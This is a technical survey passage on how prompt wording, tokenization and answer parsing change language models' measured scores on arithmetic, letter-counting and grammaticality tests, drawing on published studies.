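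### Which wordings worked, and on which tasks

The exact sentence matters, though not in a mysterious way. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen on MultiArith with text-davinci-002, including these:

| Sentence | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
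| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Every sentence that invites the model to show its working scores far above the plain question's 17.7%, and the irrelevant sentences score no higher than the plain question. Even the single word "First," is enough, since a text that starts that way will probably go on to a second step. Luck may have raised the top score a little, because it is the best of sixteen on the same problems, but the runner-up is only 1.4 points behind, so luck can't explain much. The fourth sentence comes from Reynolds and McDonell, who suggested it in 2021 without measuring its effect on a benchmark.

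Asking for steps also helped with tasks other than arithmetic. On a test where the model had to join the last letters of four names, it raised text-davinci-002's score from 0.2% to 57.6%. In another test, three people swap objects several times and the model has to say who ends up with what. Asking for steps raised its score there from 31.3%, about the level of guessing among three options, to 52.4%.

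On some tasks, asking for steps made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on two sets of arithmetic problems that don't need several steps. Accuracy went from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set and from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other, and small changes in how they asked for the final answer could shift the scores by about as much. Wei and colleagues found that worked examples helped little or not at all on one-step problems. PaLM often solved these already, and a problem with a single step has no intermediate result to write down.

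Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. For a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the expected answer is a child's room. The model gave that answer without writing out steps. With steps, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answered "house", which was also an option. The reasoning was sensible, but it led to the wrong choice. On other questions, the model concluded that several options were correct and did not pick one.

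Extra steps also led models to miss some arithmetic problems they solved without them. In one problem, adults pay $5 for a meal, children eat free, and 8 people in a group of 15 are children. The model correctly worked out that seven adults pay $35, then added the 8 children and answered 43. On GSM8K, PaLM solved 35.3% of the problems only with the sentence asking for steps, and 4.8% only without it. A few other failures occurred because Kojima and colleagues cut off text-davinci-002's output after 128 tokens. On a problem about selling chocolate bars, the model was still setting up its algebra when it reached that limit. Scores like 78.7% are therefore also lower bounds.

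### Why writing the steps down helps

GPT-3 produces each token by passing numbers through 96 layers in a fixed order. A layer does many calculations at once, but it can only use what earlier layers have produced. If the answer has to be the next token, the model must work out the entire solution within those 96 layers, however hard the problem is.

Writing gets around this limit. Once the model has written that Megan has 16 pieces, the number 16 is part of the text, and the next pass through the layers starts with it already there. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore use a chain of consecutive layers as long as

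L × (T + 1)

With forty tokens of working, GPT-3 can apply up to 3,936 layers in sequence before it finishes the answer, instead of 96. This is an upper limit, because many of the words in a solution don't state a result. Later passes can also read values that earlier passes computed, but each layer can only read values from the layers below it, so a finished result can return to the bottom of the stack only as a written token.

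Mathematicians and computer scientists have made this idea precise. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal study the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all other large language models. Earlier work had found simple problems that a transformer can't solve in general if it must answer immediately, on standard assumptions about how hard these problems are. One is simulating a machine that changes state as it reads its input, which resembles keeping track of objects through a series of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that what a transformer gains from intermediate tokens depends on how many it may write:

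- If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any such machine with a fixed number of states.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a suitably defined transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual mathematical definition of a feasible computation.

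These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and they show that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them. They don't prove that text-davinci-002 needed to write out steps for a problem as short as Megan's. A big enough model could learn to do two small sums within its layers, and text-davinci-002 got 17.7% of the MultiArith problems right without any written working. The theory does explain why writing out steps should help more when a problem has more steps that depend on earlier ones, which fits the lack of gain on one-step problems.

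Wei and colleagues tested simpler explanations by changing what the model wrote before the answer. One was that the model just needs more computation, in which case meaningless tokens should be enough. They prompted PaLM and LaMDA, another Google model, to write a row of dots as long as the equation for the problem, and the scores stayed about the same as with ordinary prompting. If the account above is right, the dots didn't help because they can't carry an intermediate result to the next pass. They add computation, but they are the same whatever the model has worked out so far.

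Worked examples might also help a model access relevant knowledge. To test this, Wei and colleagues moved the steps *after* the answer, in both the examples and the output. The prompt still contained worked examples, but the model had to answer before writing out any steps. It again scored about the same as with ordinary prompting.

Having the models write only an equation before the answer helped on problems with one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation was 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mixes up points and minutes. It happens to equal 9, the right total, but LaMDA calculated it as 6. When LaMDA wrote out the steps in words, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

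### Do the steps in the prompt have to be right?

If a model learned how to reason from worked examples, then bad reasoning in the examples should make its answers worse. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They adapted other researchers' standard worked examples, three for each task, and then wrote a second version in which the reasoning was nonsense but the final answer was still correct. In one altered example, the reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. In another, a logical expression is simplified on the grounds that English doesn't permit multiple negatives.

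The model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained heavily on computer code. Averaged over the 23 tasks, it did best with examples that showed valid steps, nearly as well with invalid steps, and worst with examples that gave only answers. Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't tuned the invalid examples. While preparing them, they discovered that the standard worked examples for at least three of the tasks already contained logical errors. Nobody seems to have noticed these errors before, and the original authors confirmed them.

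The result is less surprising given what Min and colleagues had found about random labels. In both experiments, the examples showed the model what kind of text to produce, and errors in the details did limited harm to its performance. Kojima and colleagues found a similar effect when they put worked examples from CommonsenseQA before arithmetic problems. On a multiple-choice arithmetic test, these examples raised the score from 22.4% to 31.9%, not far below the 39.0% reached with worked arithmetic examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number and the examples' multiple-choice format doesn't show the model how to answer, the score was only 27.0%, compared with 88.2% with arithmetic examples.

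Schaeffer and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that models pick up valid logic from the prompt. However, they tested only one model, and their averages combine tasks with very different results. Invalid steps may well have hurt performance a lot on some of those tasks. "Let's think step by step" is further evidence against the idea, since it contains no logic to learn from, so the model already had whatever skill it applied to the problem about Megan's candy.

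Schaeffer and colleagues go further and question whether the gains come from logical reasoning at all. Their experiment can't settle that, because they corrupted the steps in the prompt, not the steps Codex wrote itself. Codex may have written sound steps even after seeing faulty ones. Testing whether a model's own steps matter requires examining or altering those steps.

The content of the model's own working seems to account for most of the improvement, though the evidence is decent but not conclusive. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in the right answer and found sound reasoning in 48. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% contained only a minor slip, such as a miscalculation or a missing step, and the rest contained serious misunderstandings. This shows that good steps and good answers go together, but not which causes which. Telling a model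 to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer is closer to an intervention. The model still writes plenty of steps, but they are bad ones, and the score drops from 78.7% to 18.7%. This result isn't conclusive either, because a model following that instruction might have planned its wrong answer from the start. The failure of dots and of steps after the answer supports the same explanation.

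### Models that write the steps unasked

In 2022, testers had to know to ask a model for steps. Developers have since trained most chat models to write out their working on math problems without being asked, much as instruction tuning had made solved examples less necessary. Reasoning models, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning, write a long chain of thought before answering nearly every hard question.

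Asking for steps has lost most of its value. *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, compared prompts with and without a request for step-by-step thinking on graduate-level science questions. For models without built-in reasoning, the request usually raised the average score somewhat, but it also made answers vary more and sometimes caused errors on questions the model would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing from it and took considerably longer to answer.

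A small gain of this kind is weak evidence about whether steps are useful, because the model writes them under both prompts. To measure their value in a current model, a tester has to prevent the model from writing them, either by switching off its reasoning or by demanding the answer as the first word. Some tests still do this by accident, for example by tightly limiting output length. As with GPT-3's 8.1% on MultiArith, a failure under those conditions may not mean that the model lacks the ability.

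## Which failures came from the way text is split into tokens?

In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 restored only 0.44% of reversed words, even with solved examples in the prompt, but 67.2% of words with symbols inserted between their letters. The inserted symbols split a word into tokens of about one letter each, whereas a reversed word is split into larger, more arbitrary tokens. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison only hints that tokenization caused the failure. Later experiments changed how the text was split while keeping the task the same.

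### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe as a way of compressing text:

1. The vocabulary starts with every single character. (Strictly, it starts with bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so that it covers every script.)
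2. A program counts all pairs of neighboring tokens in a large sample of text.
3. It makes the most frequent pair into a new token and merges that pair wherever it occurs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developers chose in advance.

Suppose the whole sample is the five words "berry", "merry", "her", "per" and "dry".

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The words afterwards |
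|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | b·e·r·r·y, m·e·r·r·y, h·e·r, p·e·r, d·r·y |
| First | e + r | 4 | b·er·r·y, m·er·r·y, h·er, p·er, d·r·y |
| Second | r + y | 3 | b·er·ry, m·er·ry, h·er, p·er, d·ry |
| Third | er + ry | 2 | b·erry, m·erry, h·er, p·er, d·ry |

To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "cherry" becomes c·h·erry.

The model receives text as numbered tokens, not characters, and uses each number to look up a list of values it learned in training. If "er" is token 256 and "erry" is token 258, nothing in those numbers shows that both start with an e. A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled, but only indirectly, for example from training text in which someone spells out a word.

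GPT-3's tokenizer also splits numbers irregularly. A number like 710 can have its own token while 711 has none, so two numbers of the same length may split in different places. GPT-3 got most four-digit sums wrong, and this irregular splitting may have caused some of the errors.

### Reversing words and counting letters

In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, to reverse strings of letters. It got 46.4% right when the letters ran together and 75.8% when hyphens or spaces separated them in both the question and the answer. The weights were the same, so the form of the text caused about 29 points of the shortfall. The difference between 0.44% and 46.4% has other causes, since davinci-003 is a newer model and this test also includes strings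 that aren't words.

Separating the letters doesn't help on every task, and it can make a model look less capable than it is. It lowered davinci-003's score on unscrambling words from 50.8% to 16.2%, and on correcting a misspelled word from 78.8% to 64.0%. Even its score on unit conversion, which in this test only requires moving a decimal point, fell from 84.2% to 56.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 benefits less from its pretraining when text is split into single characters.

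The best-known letter-counting failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry" (*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, 2024). To answer correctly, GPT-4o needs to have learned that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two, and then add them up. GPT-4o also often miscounted the r's when tested on 7,790 English words in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025).

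*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model doesn't receive the word as a sequence of letters. This is true, but the model can still have learned how the word is spelled. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 had to spell 1,000 common words, each a single token, with spaces between the letters. It spelled 999 correctly and wrote "beckend" for "backend". So GPT-4 had the spelling of these tokens stored in its weights and could write it out on request. But it may not be able to look up the spelling of several tokens and count a letter across them before it writes the first word of its answer.

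Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested the two difficulties together. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked how many a's each contained. In one version the letters ran together, and the tokenizer merged them into tokens of two to four letters. In another, each letter was in quotation marks and followed by a comma, so each letter became its own token. GPT-4o mini either answered immediately or counted step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 1,000 strings per condition.

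| Letters in the string | Run together, at once | Run together, with steps | Separated, at once | Separated, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On strings of more than 20 letters, separating the letters hardly helped by itself, and having the model count in steps lowered the score when the letters weren't separated. A tester who tried only one of these changes would have concluded that it doesn't work. Together they raised the score from 15.1% to 81.6% on strings of 20 to 30 letters, with no change to the model's weights.

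The choice of separator also mattered. Working step by step on the shortest strings, GPT-4o mini scored 58.4% when the letters were separated by spaces and 96.8% when they were separated by quotation marks and commas. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which often merges a space with the letter next to it, so the token is no longer the letter alone. This seems plausible, but quotation marks and commas also make the string look like a list in computer code, which may help the model for other reasons.

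Rewording the question doesn't have the same effect. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), the researchers tried four of their own paraphrases for each counting task and one improved prompt written by Claude, but none made the models better at counting letters. The word whose letters are being counted is split into the same tokens under every paraphrase, so someone who only tried new wordings would have missed what Zhang and colleagues found.

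But tokenization doesn't explain all of these failures. Even with separate tokens and written steps, GPT-4o mini miscounted nearly half of the longest strings. *CharBench* (2025), a large collection of questions about the characters in words, reports that how a word splits is only weakly related to whether a model counts its letters correctly. The length of the word and the number of letters to be counted matter more. Tokenization has a clearer effect on questions about position, such as where in a word a letter stands. Models did worse on these as the token containing the letter got longer.

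These findings are compatible. *CharBench* compares ordinary words with one another, and models probably know how most tokens in those words are spelled, so counting is the harder part. Random strings of a's and b's are split into chunks that are rarely spelled out in training text, so tokenization hurts performance more there.

The newest models answer the "strawberry" question correctly, but it has become a poor test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) argues that developers have trained recent models on it, and shows GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on slight variations in November 2025, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. The researchers picked these examples from a few attempts to fool the models, so the examples don't show how often the models fail.

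*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and used proper statistics. Letting a model reason first helped on some character tasks, made no difference on others, and lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B by 6.6 points on recognizing palindromes. None of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting could reliably extract the part of a string between two given positions. The tokenizer also affected scores. Random strings, which tend to split into shorter tokens, were easier than English words in 23 comparisons and harder in 2, the opposite of what a person would expect.

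### Adding seven-digit numbers

OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a more regular tokenizer for numbers. Every string of one, two or three digits has its own token, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. People group digits from the right because the units are there. Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction matters.

They couldn't choose the tokens directly, since OpenAI's interface accepts only text. But no token contains both a digit and a comma, so a comma always forces a break. Writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 therefore makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right. This is how the two versions of one problem split, leaving out the commas' own tokens:

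```
no commas:    830|208|0  +  352|945|6  =  118|315|36
with commas:  8|302|080  +  3|529|456  =  11|831|536
```

With commas, the problem splits into three small sums. The last tokens give 080 + 456 = 536, the middle ones 302 + 529 = 831, and the first ones 8 + 3 = 11. Each token of the answer depends on the two tokens in the same position in the numbers being added, plus at most a carried 1.

The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a 1 carried from the next group makes 1183. Without commas, the first token of the answer can hold only three of those four digits, so it is 118, and the leftover 3 starts the second token. The middle groups leave 153. Its first two digits complete the second token, 315, and its last digit starts the third. The second and third tokens therefore each mix digits from two groups.

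Singh and Strouse tested the models on 90 random problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, using eight solved examples in the prompt and temperature 0. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%. Extra examples did little to close the gap. With one example instead of eight, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them.

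GPT-3.5 did about as well when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas in numbers with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs. Hardly anyone writes numbers like 8#302#080, so the model's success with commas probably didn't depend on their being familiar from the training text.

The other objection is that separators help only because they add tokens, which give the model more computation. In one test, the separators went where the tokenizer would have cut anyway, as in 830#208#0, which gives the prompt exactly as many tokens as the helpful version. This often made GPT-3.5 less accurate, and the model sometimes "corrected" the odd-looking numbers by adding zeros at the end. Padding the problems with spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't recover the lost accuracy either, so the benefit comes from where the breaks fall.

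#### The fourth digit

The errors depended largely on the length of the sum. Singh and Strouse generated another 1,300 problems and sorted them by whether the sum had more digits than both of the numbers being added. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the sum was no longer than the numbers, but only 8.25% (33 of 400) when it was longer, as in the problem above. With commas, it missed only 25 of all 1,300.

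In the 400 problems with a longer sum, every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, apart from a couple of replies that weren't a number of the right length. In the example, the fourth digit is the 3 that doesn't fit into the first token. The wrong digit looked haphazard, though it was slightly more likely to be off by one than by other amounts. Extra carries, which make a sum harder for people, had no clear effect on accuracy.

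Singh and Strouse take this pattern as a sign that GPT-3.5 follows a systematic but flawed procedure, because a model that guessed from similar sums in its training text would spread its errors around. They don't know what the procedure is. The leftover-digit explanation fits the results well, but it is based on how the digits divide into tokens, not on an examination of the model's internals.

Someone who tested GPT-3.5 only on sums with one more digit than the numbers being added, written without commas, could have reported that it can't add seven-digit numbers. The same model can add them when the prompt includes commas, even though the commas contain no information about the answer.

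GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the solved examples in the prompt showed a problem without commas, then the same problem with commas, and then the answer, GPT-3.5 followed the same steps and did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Examples that added commas only to the answer helped less; as with word problems, the model needed to rewrite the problem in a useful form before solving it.

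The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5. It shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. They suspect that larger models are better at overcoming a bad split. Google avoided this problem in PaLM, and Meta in the first two versions of Llama, by giving each digit its own token.

### Giving a model different tokens for the same text

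Adding commas or hyphens changes the text as well as the tokens. With an open-weight model, a tester can change only the tokens by skipping the tokenizer and entering any token sequence that spells the same text. For example, "cat" can be entered as one token or as three, c·a·t. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, without fine-tuning it. For arithmetic on ten-digit numbers, they grouped the digits in threes from the right. For the other tasks, they made each character a separate token.

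| Task | Usual tokens (%) | Alternative tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Finding words whose first letters spell a given string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |

This is cleaner evidence than the comma experiment because the two versions contain identical characters. Arithmetic gains by far the most. The modest gain in letter counting fits *CharBench*, since Llama still missed more than a quarter of the words when every letter was its own token.

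Zheng and colleagues built the four tasks because they expected the usual tokens to do badly on them. On 20 existing benchmarks, Llama kept an average of 79.4% of its normal performance when it read text as single characters. On GSM8K its score fell from 82% to 66%. It even fell from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, another set of tasks about spelling and letters, so a tester can't assume that character tokens will help whenever a question is about characters.

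The method's success is surprising because these models had seen only one way of splitting each word in training. Instruction tuning seems to let them cope with other splits. Models with only pretraining treated the odd tokens as misspellings and continued in the same style, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Instruction-tuned models also seemed to treat them as misspellings, but answered in normal English. The method would therefore probably have failed on the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning.

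### Hundred-digit sums

Better grouping nearly solved addition for numbers of seven to nine digits, but models still make errors on much longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested several models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model added pairs of random numbers with the same number of digits, from 1 to 100, with 100 problems at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer for every model that worked without code, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

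Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers models give when adding numbers. In a misalignment, the model adds as if one number were shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry a 1 from a column that adds up to 10. Together, these account for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

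Misalignment is clearly connected to tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens hold up to three digits, most often slipped by three places, while the Gemini models and Gemma, whose tokens hold one digit, most often slipped by one. In both cases the slip is one token wide. GPT-5 also has three-digit tokens, and on longer numbers it was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end.

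Single-digit tokens would have prevented the fourth-digit error in GPT-3.5, but the models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. A hundred-digit number is 100 tokens long for these models and only 34 for GPT-5, and the extra length perhaps makes it easier to lose track of the position.

Carry errors look more like independent accidents. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, and a problem contains n of them, then

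P(no carry error) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. With a 2% error rate per close carry, a model would get 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of such sums right. This formula fits Gemma 3 27B very well and the other models less well, partly because several of them make fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

#### Could a better prompt have helped?

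Bie and colleagues write in a footnote that they tried several other prompts and found none that did significantly better. They don't list those prompts, so it's unclear whether any put commas in the numbers, the obvious thing to try with GPT-5's tokenizer. The prompt they used ends with "Write just the answer", and they don't state the models' reasoning settings, so some models may have had to answer without any intermediate reasoning. They also write in the footnote that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the form of the prompt. Defenders of Davis and Marcus's list made the same argument about GPT-3.

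Gemini 2.5 Pro made hardly any errors when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its few errors occurred when it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

Newer models do much better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared his arithmetic system with ten language models, setting the strongest to a high level of reasoning. His prompt asked for the exact integer in a box and didn't forbid intermediate steps. He gave each model 20 sums at each length, and the table shows how many it got right.

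| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 20 out of 20 is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and Mohsenvand doesn't state whether the models had access to tools. Even so, the claim that frontier models in general break down well before 100 digits no longer holds. Mohsenvand changed the models, the prompt and the reasoning setting at once, so the result doesn't refute the finding about GPT-5 and the other 2025 models. Only a new test of GPT-5 at a stated reasoning level, with and without commas, could show how much of its failure came from Bie and colleagues' prompt.

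Many of the misses on the longest sums happened because the model ran out of tokens, not because it added incorrectly. At 1,000 digits, Gemini 4 Argon used up its 32,768 tokens on 8 of its 11 misses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 17 of its 18. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out. Their wrong answers were complete and looked like all the others, but had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits.

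## Which failures came from how the answer was asked for or read?

A model can work out the right answer and still get no point, because the script that scores the test doesn't find it. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their zero-shot tests twice, changing only the phrase that asks for the final answer. One phrase named the allowed answers, as in "The answer (Yes or No) is". The other was simply "The answer is". The questions were the same, and so was the model, text-davinci-002. These are the percentages of correct answers:

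| Task | Question only, answers named | Question only, plain phrase | With steps, answers named | With steps, plain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 53.8 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.3 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 33.6 | 67.5 | 61.8 |

Coin Flip asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people's turns. StrategyQA asks general-knowledge questions that take several facts to answer. Both have yes/no answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and 12.7% is much worse than knowing nothing. Most of the outputs probably contained no "yes" or "no" for the script to read. If the readable ones were no better than guesses, only about a quarter were readable. (The scores alone can't rule out that the model answered in the right form and was wrong with unusual consistency.)

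The plain phrase raised both scores by more than 40 points, but only to about the level of guessing. On 500 coin questions, 53.8% is within the range expected from random guessing. On StrategyQA's 2,290 questions, 54.3% is too high for random guessing, but a model could reach that score by favoring the more common answer. The plain phrase got the model to answer in the right format but revealed little or no skill. Skill appeared on Coin Flip once the model wrote out its steps, but it didn't appear on StrategyQA.

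The wording of the answer request changes how much step-by-step prompting appears to help. On StrategyQA, steps add 42 points when the request names the possible answers, but take away two with the plain phrase. The plain phrase is not always better, since the model scored almost 16 points lower with it on Date Understanding, where the other phrase asks for a letter from A to F.

### How a script reads an answer

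In most tests, the model writes freely and a small program called a parser extracts the answer. For arithmetic, Kojima and colleagues' parser deletes commas and takes the first number, so it reads "probably 375 and 376", their own example, as 375. It would also read "She had 9 and gave away 3, so 6 are left" as 9 rather than 6. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter that could be an option, so it reads a reply that begins with "Both" as B.

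A parser can also err in the model's favor. One CommonsenseQA question asks what is necessary for getting in shape. After writing out its steps, text-davinci-002 answered "B, C, and D". Kojima and colleagues list this in their error analysis as a case where the model couldn't choose, but their parsing rule extracts B, which is the expected answer.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can avoid using a parser by offering fixed options, such as the letters A to E or the words "Yes" and "No", and taking the one with the highest probability. This always produces an answer, but a model may lean towards one option whatever the question. If it leans strongly towards "Yes", it will wrongly answer questions whose answer is "No", even if its probability for "Yes" drops sharply on exactly those questions.

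Testers can measure some abilities without asking the model anything. To find out whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. But probability depends on a lot besides grammar. In an example from Futrell (2026), GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable, presumably because its words are more common.

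Linguists get around this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. GPT-2 finds "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times as probable as the same sentence with "key". Over many pairs, the score is

accuracy = the share of pairs in which P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence)

and guessing gives 50%.

### Asking about a sentence or measuring its probability

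Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct probability measurements on the same models. They used three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three OpenAI models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. To test grammar, they used 735 minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

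In the direct method, Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the two sentences. In the other, they asked the model about one sentence at a time, such as whether it is "a good sentence of English", and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They call this a metalinguistic judgment, because the model has to use language to report on language. They tried three wordings of the question.

The direct method gave the best score in nearly every comparison, and this was also true when the task was to predict a word or choose the more plausible of two. There were a few exceptions, such as the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given an instruction. Models that did better than chance on single sentences improved when the question showed them both sentences and asked which was better. Answers agreed less with the direct measurements the further the question was from plain next-word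 prediction.

Part of the gap comes from a bias toward answering "Yes", which affects yes/no questions but is removed by comparing the sentences with each other. A hypothetical model might give "Yes" a probability of 90% after a good sentence and 60% after a bad one. It distinguishes the two, but it answers "Yes" both times and scores 50%. This bias can't explain the whole gap, though, because the direct method generally kept its lead when the question presented both sentences together.

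Hu and Levy conclude that failure on questions of this kind is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical rule. They didn't include solved examples in the prompt, which might have helped the model answer. They also couldn't test chat models, because OpenAI doesn't provide the necessary probabilities for them. OpenAI has since stopped providing these probabilities for another model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Researchers can now test many commercial models only by asking them questions.

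### The dispute over eighty sentences

In December 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported a negative result of this kind in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They wanted to know whether language models could serve as theories of human language. They tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on 80 sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model ten times about each sentence, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

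| Model | Correct (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6 | 89.1 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 |

Since half of the sentences were grammatical, a model that always answered yes would score 50%. The figures for text-davinci-003 imply that it answered yes to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. None of the models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The 80 people who judged the same sentences did far better on the ungrammatical ones and changed their answers less than the models did.

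The models often gave different answers to the same question. Some of this variation may be due to random sampling, because Dentella and colleagues used the default settings. To check whether it explained the low scores, they kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence. The share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, so the variation had made the bias toward "yes" look smaller than it was. They concluded that the models were not sensitive to the violations that made sentences ungrammatical.

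In their reply, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald, Levy and colleagues (2024) wrote a partner for each of the original sentences to make a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The key that the man who the dog bit dropped was lost". People scored only 47.1% on the center-embedding sentences, which makes those sentences poorly suited to revealing a difference between people and models.

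The lower the probability a model assigned to a sentence relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted the sentence. The correlations were −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

Hu and colleagues then gave the models the exact instructions that people had received, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance, so the bias had not caused text-davinci-003's low score.

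Some of the answer key is debatable too. It marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, for example, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of that type. It also marks "themselves" as wrong when used as a singular pronoun, though many English speakers use it that way, so a model that agreed with those speakers would lose points.

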